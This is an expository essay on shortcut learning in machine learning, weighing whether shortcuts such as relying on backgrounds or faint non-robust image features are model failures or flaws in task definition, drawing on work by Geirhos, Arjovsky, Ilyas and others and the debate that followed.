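# Whether shortcuts are model failures or flaws in the task definition

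## What a shortcut is and when researchers call one a fault

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on a model's training data, and on test data of the same kind, but is not the rule the model's builders intended. A program for recognising cows, for example, may respond to the grass that cows usually stand on. It will label most photographs correctly but mislabel a cow on a beach. Researchers have reported shortcuts in image recognition, language processing, medical diagnosis and game-playing programs. Shortcuts persist in larger models. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists today's large language models among the systems that exploit quirks of their datasets.

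Researchers disagree about what has gone wrong when this happens. Some say the model failed, since its job was to recognise cows and it did something else. Others say the task was badly defined, since the builders supplied data on which relying on grass worked as well as anything else. Those who blame the model will change the learning method, while those who blame the task will change the data, the labels or the test.

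### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. To make one that tells cows from camels, its builders collect photographs (the examples) and attach the correct answer (the label) to each. In a procedure called supervised learning, an algorithm then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers in many small steps so that its outputs match the labels more often. The builders specify the answer for each photograph but never describe what a cow looks like, and the adjustments produce some rule that gives those answers.

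People chose where to point the camera and which photographs to keep. The training distribution is that whole process, together with the probability of each kind of picture it produces. Builders normally hold back a random portion of the collection, train the model on the rest, and then measure its accuracy on the held-back portion. This is a same-distribution test (the technical literature writes "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed), because both portions come from the same process. It detects a model that has memorised its examples, but it cannot detect one that relies on a regularity both portions share.

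Suppose that 95% of the cows in the collection stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A rule that ignores the animals and answers "cow" for green ground and "camel" for beige scores 95% on the training photographs and about 95% on the held-out ones. The builders need a stress test to expose this rule, meaning examples on which the shortcut and the intended feature (here, the animal's appearance) give different answers. The colour rule scores zero on photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass.

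The cows and camels come from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a training method that would disregard such backgrounds. The closest real measurement was published a year earlier, in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) first gave a commercial labelling service three photographs of cows, in pasture and on the beach, as an illustration. They then tested a classifier on pictures from camera traps, the fixed cameras ecologists use to photograph passing animals. Its error was 19.06% on new pictures from the locations in its training data and 41.04% on pictures from other locations. Later papers sometimes conflate the two works. For example, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes Beery and colleagues as having trained a network to tell camels from cows, although their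 illustration included no camels.

According to Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, newer models that handle images and text together still rely on backgrounds, though to a lesser extent. As a result, they can report an object that isn't in the picture because similar scenes usually contain it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes this failure partly to the pairing of objects and backgrounds in training data.

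### Where a shortcut sits among decision rules

Most later work starts from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. The widest class contains every possible rule, including hopeless ones such as "answer cow whenever the picture contains a dark pixel". A smaller class contains the rules that label the training photographs correctly. Some of these have overfitted, for instance by matching each training picture to its remembered label, and they fail on held-out pictures from the same distribution. A still smaller class passes that test too. It contains the intended rule, which keeps working when the data change, and every other rule in it is a shortcut.

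In their demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network on drawings of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two perfectly well: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing because it had learned to classify them by position.

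People would classify the drawings by shape, which Geirhos and colleagues take to be the intended solution. They also concede that which rule is intended is "in the eye of the beholder", and that the network could not have learned the difference from the training data. Researchers can measure whether a rule belongs to the last class, but whether a rule in that class is a shortcut depends on what the builders intended and on which changes to the data they think the model should be able to handle.

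### The model failed, or the task was badly defined

The cow example gives a simple case for blaming the model, because each photograph contained an animal whose shape was enough to determine the label, but the network used the ground instead. People do not make this mistake. Geirhos and colleagues note that context affects people too, since they recognise an object faster where they expect it, but their answers suffer much less when the context is missing. Arjovsky and colleagues complain that the pursuit of low training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data". *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) adds some theoretical support by proving that, in one simple setting, an easy, unintended feature competes with the intended one during training and eventually suppresses it.

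Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis (2020) take the opposite view in *Shortcuts*, published in The Gradient. They argue that position and shape are both valid solutions under the constraints of the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) reach a similar view of images that a model misreads after a tiny alteration. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they attribute these errors to a mismatch between what people mean by robustness and the geometry of the data.

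This defence is stronger for the cows than for the stars, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose that many of the animals are distant or half hidden, so that shape alone gives the right answer 90% of the time, and that its errors are unrelated to the background. Let cows and camels be equally common. If the shape in a picture suggests a cow but the ground is sand, a cow produces this combination with probability 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and a camel with probability 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. The odds are about two to one for the camel. If these are the only two clues, the rule with the fewest errors on this distribution follows the ground whenever they conflict, so it is the grass rule. The shortcut is only one of the rules that fit the training data for the stars and moons, but for the blurry cows it is the most accurate rule, and a better learner would arrive at it more reliably.

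Geirhos and colleagues take a position between these two verdicts. They argue that a shortcut arises only when the data make it available and the learner combines the available features in a way that uses it. The best evidence for the learner's role is in a footnote to their toy example. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have learned the position shortcut, so the same drawings and labels would have led to a different rule in a different network. A network's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well is called its inductive bias, and it determines which of those rules the network learns.

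The verdict seems to me to depend on the case, and the cases divide fairly cleanly. When two rules fit the data equally well, the data did not favor the intended one, but the choice of network decided which was learned. When the shortcut fits better, as with the blurry cows, a complaint about the learner has to rest on something other than accuracy on the training distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues hold both views at once. A few lines before the word "recklessly", they write that machines "justifiably inherit" the biases of their data.

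### What "spurious" means

Critics of the grass rule usually call the grass a spurious feature and its link with cows a spurious correlation. In statistics, according to Suppes in *Problems of Causal Analysis in the Social Sciences*, two variables are spuriously correlated if the correlation vanishes when one holds a third variable constant. More loosely, a correlation is spurious if it is real but neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The range of the tide and the brightness of the night vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious. It is also stable, so one could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night.

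In this sense the grass is spurious wherever the photo is taken, since a camel that walks onto a meadow is still a camel. People in machine learning mainly mean something else. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) start from the statistical meaning, then explain that certain correlations are "spurious" because they tend to change when real-world data shift. They formally define the spurious attribute as non-predictive of the label, although it causes trouble only because it does predict the label in the training data.

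Li and colleagues, who complain that the field lacks a unified definition, list three others in use: a shortcut feature is one that fails when the distribution shifts, one whose link with the label is non-causal, or one that small perturbations can disrupt. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a fourth, based on information, which is one of the field's more careful definitions. It counts a feature as spurious if, during training, the feature gives the model information about the label that the core (intended) feature does not, but gives no extra information once the model is in use. The blurry cows fit this definition exactly. The stars and moons, the field's best-known toy example of a shortcut, contain no spurious feature under it, because shape already determines the label and position adds no information.

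To find out what researchers mean in practice, Bell and Wang searched the Semantic Scholar database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and an open-access copy. They drew 200 of these at random, discarded the irrelevant and poor ones, and added 16 papers that the remaining 49 cited often. Both of them read and coded these 65 papers and agreed on a list of reasons authors give for objecting to a correlation. They then went through the other 513 papers with a research assistant and kept 222, for a total of 287.

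The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was poor generalizability, meaning that the correlation does not hold on data the model has not seen (126 papers, 44%). The next was irrelevance to the task (104 papers, 36%), followed by social or ethical harm (80 papers, 28%). In 53 papers (18%), the reason was that a person doing the same task would not use the correlation. Only 12 papers (4%) defined spuriousness causally. The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper could count under several headings.

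These numbers record what authors wrote, often loosely and in passing, and the coders had to interpret it. The search would also miss papers that treat the same problem under another name, such as dataset bias. The readers of the second batch already had a list of grounds, so their finding that the list sufficed deserves limited weight. Still, causal definitions would remain scarce even if many papers had been miscoded. Bell and Wang also conclude that whether a correlation is spurious rarely depends on a property of the data and more often depends on what a developer or user intends or expects.

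Their discussion of relevance shows that whether a feature is relevant depends on the list of labels. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train a generation of image classifiers, has a category for the tench, a freshwater fish. One picture in it shows a person posing with a freshly caught tench. ImageNet has no label for "angler" or "person", so the fish is the object and the person is background, though a different list of labels would have made the person the object. Under ImageNet's labels, a model that uses the person to arrive at "tench" has used an irrelevant feature.

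### The same grass on a farm and in a world survey

Two hypothetical classifiers identify animals by the ground they stand on. One counts the animals for the feed order on a farm that keeps cows on a meadow and camels in a sandy paddock, with one camera covering both. The other is used in a worldwide survey, in which thousands of cameras record which large animals live where.

On the first ground, generalizability, the farm's classifier is acceptable as long as the fences keep the animals where they are, but the survey's is at fault because the survey will include cattle on beaches and camels on green steppe. Even a single farm may not be a single distribution, however. In *Cross-Camera Cow Identification via Disentangled Representation Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) photographed sixty Holstein cows at five points between the barn and the milking parlour on one commercial farm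 in China. Their task was harder than telling species apart, because the model had to identify individual cows. A baseline model trained on some of the cameras averaged 51.9% on a nearby camera it had not trained on. Their method, which tries to separate the coat pattern from the effects of the camera, reached 86.0%.

The two tasks also differ in whether the background is relevant. The farmer put the camels in the sandy paddock, so the paddock is good evidence of what an animal in it is, and ordering feed doesn't require any zoology. In the survey, the ecologists are partly trying to find out which habitats the animals use. A classifier that infers species from habitat will report camels in deserts and cows in pastures regardless of which animals are there, so the resulting map will only repeat the classifier's assumptions about where each species lives.

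Comparison with human judgement does little to separate the two cases. A farmhand who sees a distant blur in the sandy paddock will call it a camel, and a field biologist uses habitat in much the same way, but neither would still call a cow a camel at ten paces. By this standard, a model in either place may use the background as long as it doesn't rely on it alone. Janouskova and colleagues object for a related reason to dismissing all links between object and background as spurious, since an object that is small or half hidden may be unrecognisable without its surroundings. They cite an earlier experiment on part of ImageNet in which a classifier that saw only backgrounds correctly classified nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier had got wrong.

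The harm an error does depends on what the pictures are used for. A miscount on the farm wastes some hay. An error in the survey would affect animals outside their usual range, which may be the populations that conservationists most need to hear about. Even on the farm, with the same animals and pictures, the grass rule would be worthless if the farmer had installed the camera to learn of broken fences, because it labels a cow that has strayed into the sandy paddock as a camel.

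### Which distributions count

Researchers most often call a shortcut a fault because it does not generalise, but no function generalises to every distribution. For any feature, including shape, one can describe a world in which it misleads, such as one where breeders have produced camels that look like cows. Bell and Wang compare this to Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, and observe that if a correlation had to hold under all distributions, all correlations would be spurious. A critic must therefore say which distributions matter. By Bell and Wang's account, researchers rarely do, and the usual phrases do not help much. A "natural" shift, for example, might mean pictures from the next city or from another continent.

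A worked example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how much turns on the answer. They judge a rule f by its error in the worst environment it may have to face,

R(f) = max R_e(f), for e in E,

where R_e(f) is the error of the rule in environment e, and E is the set of environments that count. The task is to predict a number Y from two others. X1 is a cause of Y, and X2 is an effect of it. The training data come from two environments. In the first, Y departs from X1 with a variance of 10, and in the second with a variance of 20. In both, X2 tracks Y closely, with an error of variance 1.

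The effect, X2, therefore predicts Y far better than the cause, X1, does. The best fit in the first environment gives X2 a weight of 0.91 and X1 a weight of 0.09, and its mean squared error is just under 1 in both environments. A rule that uses only X1 has errors of 10 and 20. But Arjovsky and colleagues also include in E an environment where X2 is one million regardless of Y. There the fitted rule is off by hundreds of thousands, while the rule that uses only X1 does no worse than before. Someone who expects only conditions like those in training should therefore prefer the fitted rule, but someone who wants a rule that works across all of E must reject it.

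Researchers who work with camera traps have the same disagreement over real pictures. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a study of 47,279 images from Parks Canada in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) concludes from such results that a model should be tested at unseen sites, rather than on a random held-out portion of the data, before anyone relies on it in the field. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) disputes that most users need this test, because ecologists mainly want reliable recognition at one fixed site over a long period, during which the seasons, habitat changes and migration alter both the animals and the scenery. A rule that relied on the look of one clearing would immediately fail a test at new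 sites, but it might pass a test at that clearing until snow changed the scenery.

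## Image features that predict the label and that people cannot see

The grass behind a cow is visible, so anyone who suspects that shortcut can check for it. Image classifiers also respond to patterns too faint for people to notice. Researchers know of these patterns mainly through adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly, in the way that most increases the model's error, so that it gives a wrong answer. A person still sees the same dog in the altered picture, but the model labels it an aeroplane. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that models often give these wrong answers with high confidence.

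Ilyas and colleagues argued that the faint patterns do predict the label in the photographs people collect, so this is often not the model failure it appears to be. If they are right, a model that uses these patterns is in the same position as one that uses the grass.

### How an attack works

Most of the experiments in this debate use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect the error. An attacker makes the same calculation for the numbers in the picture and changes those instead of the network. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts all the colour values slightly to make a chosen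 wrong answer more likely, trims the change if it exceeds a set limit, and repeats these steps ten to a hundred times or more.

Some researchers limit how much each colour value can change. A limit of 8/255, for example, allows a shift of up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Others limit the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, shifts each colour value by just over 2 steps.

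The main defence is adversarial training. At each step the algorithm attacks the current network and then adjusts it to classify the attacked pictures correctly. Researchers call the resulting model robust, meaning robust to small changes of this kind.

Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to overfitting and the nonlinearity of neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to linearity instead. If a network roughly adds up its inputs, thousands of invisible shifts can add up to a large change in the output. In all of these explanations, the cause was in the network, but Ilyas and colleagues looked for it in the photographs.

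### Useful features and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Writing E for the average over the training distribution, they call a feature useful if, for some ρ greater than 0,

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

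which means that the feature correlates with the label. They call it robustly useful if, for some γ greater than 0,

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where the minimum runs over every alteration δ that the attacker may make. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the attacker can push its average correlation with the label below zero.

Two invented features show the difference. The first is the brightness of one large patch, which is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The second is the sum of 2,500 other colour values, each equal to 0.04 times the label (+1 or −1) plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the label from one of these values succeeds only about 52% of the time. In the sum, however, the label is multiplied by 100 while the standard deviation of the noise grows only to 50,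 so the sign of the sum matches the label almost 98% of the time. Scaled to a variance of 1, the sum has a usefulness of 0.89.

An attacker who is allowed to shift every value by 0.08 can reduce the patch's usefulness only from 0.90 to 0.82. The same attacker can move the sum by 2,500 × 0.08 = 200, from 100 on the correct side to 100 on the wrong side, so the sum's usefulness under attack is −0.89.

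Ordinary training takes no account of this difference. In the simplest version of the theory, a classifier gives each feature a weight w, adds a constant b, and answers with the sign of the total. The training loss, the quantity that the algorithm tries to make small, is

L = −E[ y · (b + Σ w · f(x)) ].

If the two classes are equally common, the term with b averages to zero and the loss becomes −Σ w · E[ y · f(x) ]. Each feature now affects the loss only through its usefulness, which is 0.90 for the patch and 0.89 for the sum. The formula doesn't account for how either feature changes when someone alters the picture. Adversarial training instead averages over the worst alteration of each picture. The patch then lowers the loss by 0.82 per unit of weight, while the sum raises it by 0.89, so minimizing the loss favors discarding the sum. Ilyas and colleagues chose this loss for simplicity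 and note that the framework extends to the losses used in practice.

### A dataset with the faint features removed

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by first trying to remove them. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, say a frog, they recorded the activity in the network's last layer before the output. They then picked another training picture at random, say a truck, altered its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activity as the frog, and labelled the result "frog". The features that this network uses now fit the label. Any other features in the picture come from the truck, and because the truck was picked at random, they don't predict the label on average.

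They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, with no attacks, and tested it on the original photographs. As a control, they built another dataset by the same procedure, using an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

| Training | Unaltered test pictures | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
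| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%, so whether ordinary training produces a fully vulnerable network depends on the data. The new network still fell far short of the adversarially trained one, which Ilyas and colleagues attributed to imperfect generalisation and to differences between the altered pictures and real ones. Under the weaker attack, one network of this type was 77.33% accurate on the altered pictures it had trained on, 62.49% on new pictures altered in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary photographs.

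### Two datasets that look mislabelled

In other experiments, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the faint features are enough by themselves. For example, they altered a photograph of a cat, with a change of length at most 0.5, until an ordinary network classified it as a ship, and then labeled the altered photograph "ship". They treated every other training picture in the same way. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

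They made two versions. In the random-label dataset, they drew the target class at random for each picture. In the shifted-label dataset, the target was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". A network trained normally reached 95.3% test accuracy, compared with 63.3% for one trained on the random-label dataset and 43.7% for one trained on the shifted-label dataset. Guessing would give 10%. On a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine classes, the three accuracies were 96.6%, 87.9% and 64.4%.

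The 43.7% accuracy with shifted labels is the lowest CIFAR-10 figure but the strongest evidence. When the labels are random, the visible cat has no average relation to the label, so a slight visible trace of the attack could supply some of the accuracy. An attack towards "ship", for instance, might tint the picture blue. With shifted labels, the visible cat predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that learned this rule would call cats "deer" and get almost every test picture wrong. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns, even though the visible rule fitted the training labels just as well.

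Ilyas and colleagues found that this network scored only 16.2% on the shifted labels. They also rebuilt the dataset by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose features are hard to reverse with such small changes. A network trained on that version showed the opposite pattern, scoring 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, because it had little to learn from except the visible shapes.

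Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one network also fools another trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label dataset. The designs that learned the most from it were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often.

### The exchange in Distill

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published comments on the paper, with replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much visible information the attacks had let through. Goh took ten features from a linear classifier whose robustness can be verified by calculation, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. With the random-label dataset, it scored 23.5% on the ordinary test. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which matches the ImageNet result, but the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%.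 Guessing would score 10%, so leakage could account for about a quarter of the improvement over guessing, and Goh describes the estimate as a weak lower bound. With the shifted-label dataset, the classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh advised caution about the random-label result and accepted the shifted-label result.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) exposed a flaw in the definition of such features. A feature can combine a robust, useful part with a useless part that is easy to change. The combination still correlates with the label because of its robust part, but an attacker can push it either way through the useless part. It therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although everything useful in it is robust. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conceded that their theory allows this but showed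 that the shifted-label experiment rules it out. An attack on such a feature would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part paired with the wrong label, so the new network would have failed the test.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build adversarial examples that contain no useful features. An ordinary attack alters the picture until one network gives the wrong answer. Nakkiran also required that ten other networks, trained from different random starting values, keep giving the right one. With alterations limited to 8/255, these examples fooled their target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had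 learned nothing general from the alterations.

In the same experiment, with ordinary attacks at 8/255, Nakkiran's network scored 23.7% on the true labels but 40.4% on the shifted ones. It had therefore relied more on the visible shapes, which is awkward for Ilyas and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues cite their own scores, 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones, to show that networks rely more on the faint features. Nakkiran used a smaller network and a different limit, and such choices evidently affect which features a network relies on more. Even so, 23.7% is far more than visible shapes could give, so the existence of the faint features does not depend on those choices.

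Nakkiran also described a toy dataset in which every picture is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. This data has no fragile features in any ordinary sense, and a simple rule based on brightness withstands a shift of 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A shift of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. To fit a white picture wrongly labelled "black", the longer-trained network had to change its answer abruptly between nearly identical pictures.

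Real datasets contain wrong labels too. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020) found several in CIFAR and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and identified them as one cause of adversarial vulnerability. Removing the wrong labels did not eliminate the vulnerability. The researchers also attribute it to poor training, because ordinary procedures favour simple boundaries between classes, which may be less robust.

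In a footnote, Nakkiran called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, such as the brightness of the patch, one can define another that equals it on every picture the distribution can produce but has the opposite sign on slightly altered pictures that the distribution never produces. Usefulness is averaged only over pictures from the distribution, so the two features are equally useful, but an attacker can reverse the second one. By this definition every dataset has non-robust features, so having them does not distinguish CIFAR-10 from any other dataset. The objection seems correct, so the substance of the claim has to come from the experiments, which concern features that networks actually learn.

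Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs, meaning accidents of a particular model that have nothing to do with the data. They replied that they had claimed only that others are not bugs, so fixing the bugs would not remove the problem. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support, because models learned nothing from examples that did not transfer, which is what one would expect if transfer comes from shared features. They denied having said that adversarial examples are "purely a result of the dataset", since data may contain a fragile, predictive pattern that only certain network designs can learn.

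They also answered Eric Wallace's suggestion that the new network merely copies the old one through its labels, a process known as distillation. They replied that this is what they had proposed, and that copying helps only if the copied features are good. In their example, a mediocre model that associates green backgrounds with frogs labels a horse on a lawn "frog", and a second model trained on such labels learns that green means frog, which is often true.

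### Whether the features help outside supervised classification

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that these experiments test usefulness too narrowly, because in all of them a network learned from labels and then had to predict labels. A feature that captures something real about a picture should, they argue, also help methods that learn without labels. They tried three such methods. One learns to match altered versions of the same picture, another to fill in hidden patches, and the third to remove added noise. They applied each method to pictures built to carry only robust or only non-robust features, fitted a simple classifier to what the network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with natural photographs.

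On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across these methods and ordinary supervised learning was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features, although the non-robust features had worked well in supervised learning. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between supervised networks and those trained with the other methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

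The low ratio has another possible explanation. In the non-robust dataset, the labels match the faint pattern and conflict with the visible picture. A network that learned without labels to represent what is visible would therefore give the final classifier almost nothing that predicts the labels, even if the faint pattern carried plenty of information about them. The test does show that networks trained for other purposes tend not to pick up these patterns. It is doubtful that this makes the patterns unreal, because someone who only wants a classifier has no reason to require that its features also help restore a noisy photograph.

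### How far an attack moves features of the data

Some adversarial examples may exploit features while others are bugs, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how common each kind is. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the network under attack, identical except for their random starting values, and averaged the copies' outputs. For each successful attack, they measured how far this average moved between the original picture and the altered one, then divided by the typical distance between the averages for real pictures of the two classes involved. A score of 1 means that the alteration changed the copies' average output as much as substituting a real picture of the other class typically would. A score near 0 means that the alteration affected almost nothing but the network under attack, which Crawford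 and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

They give the share of bugs among successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model under three cutoffs:

| Limit per colour value | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Bugs, if the score must be below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Bugs, if it must be below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
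| Bugs, if it must be below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

By the loosest cutoff, 64.3% of successful attacks at 1/255 were bugs, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The share falls under every cutoff, but the 1/255 figure depends heavily on which cutoff is used and covers only the minority of pictures on which so weak an attack succeeds. When an ordinary attack can make large enough changes to a picture, it almost always alters something that the other copies also use.

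The score separates weaknesses peculiar to one network from those that the shared training setup regularly produces, but it does not isolate the effect of the data. The copies share a design and a training method as well as a dataset, so a weakness common to all of them could come from any of the three.

A change in training method still supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization, which favors solutions where small changes in the network's internal numbers have little effect. At 1/255, the share of bugs under the loosest cutoff fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. The average length of the change needed to move the shared features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. Sharpness-aware minimization therefore removed many bugs specific to the individual network without reducing its reliance on fragile features.

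Crawford and colleagues' result for the robust dataset bears most directly on whether the data are at fault. A network trained on their version of the dataset kept 42.2% accuracy against attacks of strength 3/255, where an ordinary network kept 3.7%. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while a network adversarially trained on the original photographs kept 61.6%. Even by the loosest cutoff, only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 counted as bugs, so the network had learned non-robust features from pictures that supposedly contained none. They explain this with evidence that a robust feature can consist of many non-robust ones. A network trained on pictures of the robust feature can learn its non-robust parts, since what counts as a feature depends partly on how the network processes its input.

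Li and colleagues had already found, using a stronger set of attacks, that networks trained on such data were only weakly robust. A weaker version of the original inference still holds. Changing only the images did make networks harder to fool, so the images are part of the cause. But nobody in these experiments eliminated the vulnerability by changing a dataset and then training as usual. The images contain fragile patterns, and ordinary training produces networks that rely on them. Changing the training has worked much better than changing the data.

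Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, place more of the cause inside the network. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so each feature slightly activates others. This interference is small on normal pictures, but an attacker can activate many features slightly and together they overwhelm the one that matters. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition led to more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only with an indirect measure of superposition. Their account could also explain the mislabelled datasets, since an attack that works through interference would still activate useful features. If it is right, a network with more dimensions could learn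 from the same photographs and be harder to fool.

### From "it generalises" to "it is legitimate"

It is tempting to read the 43.7% as an acquittal of the model, by an argument of this kind:

1. Non-robust features improve accuracy on new pictures from the training distribution.
2. The builders trained the model for accuracy on such pictures.
3. Therefore the model's use of these features is legitimate.

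The conclusion also needs the premise that the builders wanted only accuracy on that distribution. The grass rule satisfies the first two statements as well. If those two statements were enough, no shortcut could be illegitimate, because a shortcut by definition passes a test on the same distribution. The experiments do rule out the possibility that the faint patterns are only accidents of a finite sample.

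Features are usually called spurious because they generalise poorly to other data. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) tests for this on five sets of small medical images. On tissue slides, a network trained only on non-robust features reached 59.24% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. An ordinary network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%, so non-robust features seem to add about twelve points when the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. Blurring the images, adding noise or changing the contrast reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 24.89% and the adversarially trained network's only to 45.78%. On retinal scans, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 82.90% on clean images to 27.72% on degraded ones, while the adversarially trained network's fell from 72.60% to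 60.90%. Only the chest X-rays for pneumonia did not follow this pattern.

These were artificial changes to low-resolution images, and training the networks to handle them, which Mouton and colleagues did not do, might have narrowed the gap. Still, the same features help on one distribution and hurt on another. Mouton and colleagues would keep these features where only accuracy under unchanged conditions matters, and avoid them where conditions may shift or a physician needs to understand the diagnosis.

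Even on the original distribution, a feature that predicts the label on average can mislead on some pictures. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 of them, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 2,140. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's errors on those 2,140 to faint features that point to the wrong class. When they filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network got 31.8% of these pictures right. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had selected pictures on which it scored zero, so any change in its answers could only raise the score. Trimming 2% from the edges removed 738 pictures from the group and brought in 873 others, as we would expect if many were borderline cases. Networks of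 different designs also had few such pictures in common, so the errors evidently depend on the network as much as on the picture.

Security is another reason to reject the inference, because a same-distribution test contains no attacker. A builder who expects one has a requirement that is not captured in the labelled photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, describing robustness as a standard that people bring to the data and concluding that builders who want it must explicitly include it in training.

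Ignoring fragile features often lowers accuracy, as with the tissue slides, but not always. Ilyas and colleagues also construct a two-dimensional dataset in which both coordinates predict the label, but a classifier could ignore the fragile one and be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Training with any standard loss still produces an accurate classifier that depends on the fragile coordinate.

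## When training prefers a shortcut to the intended feature

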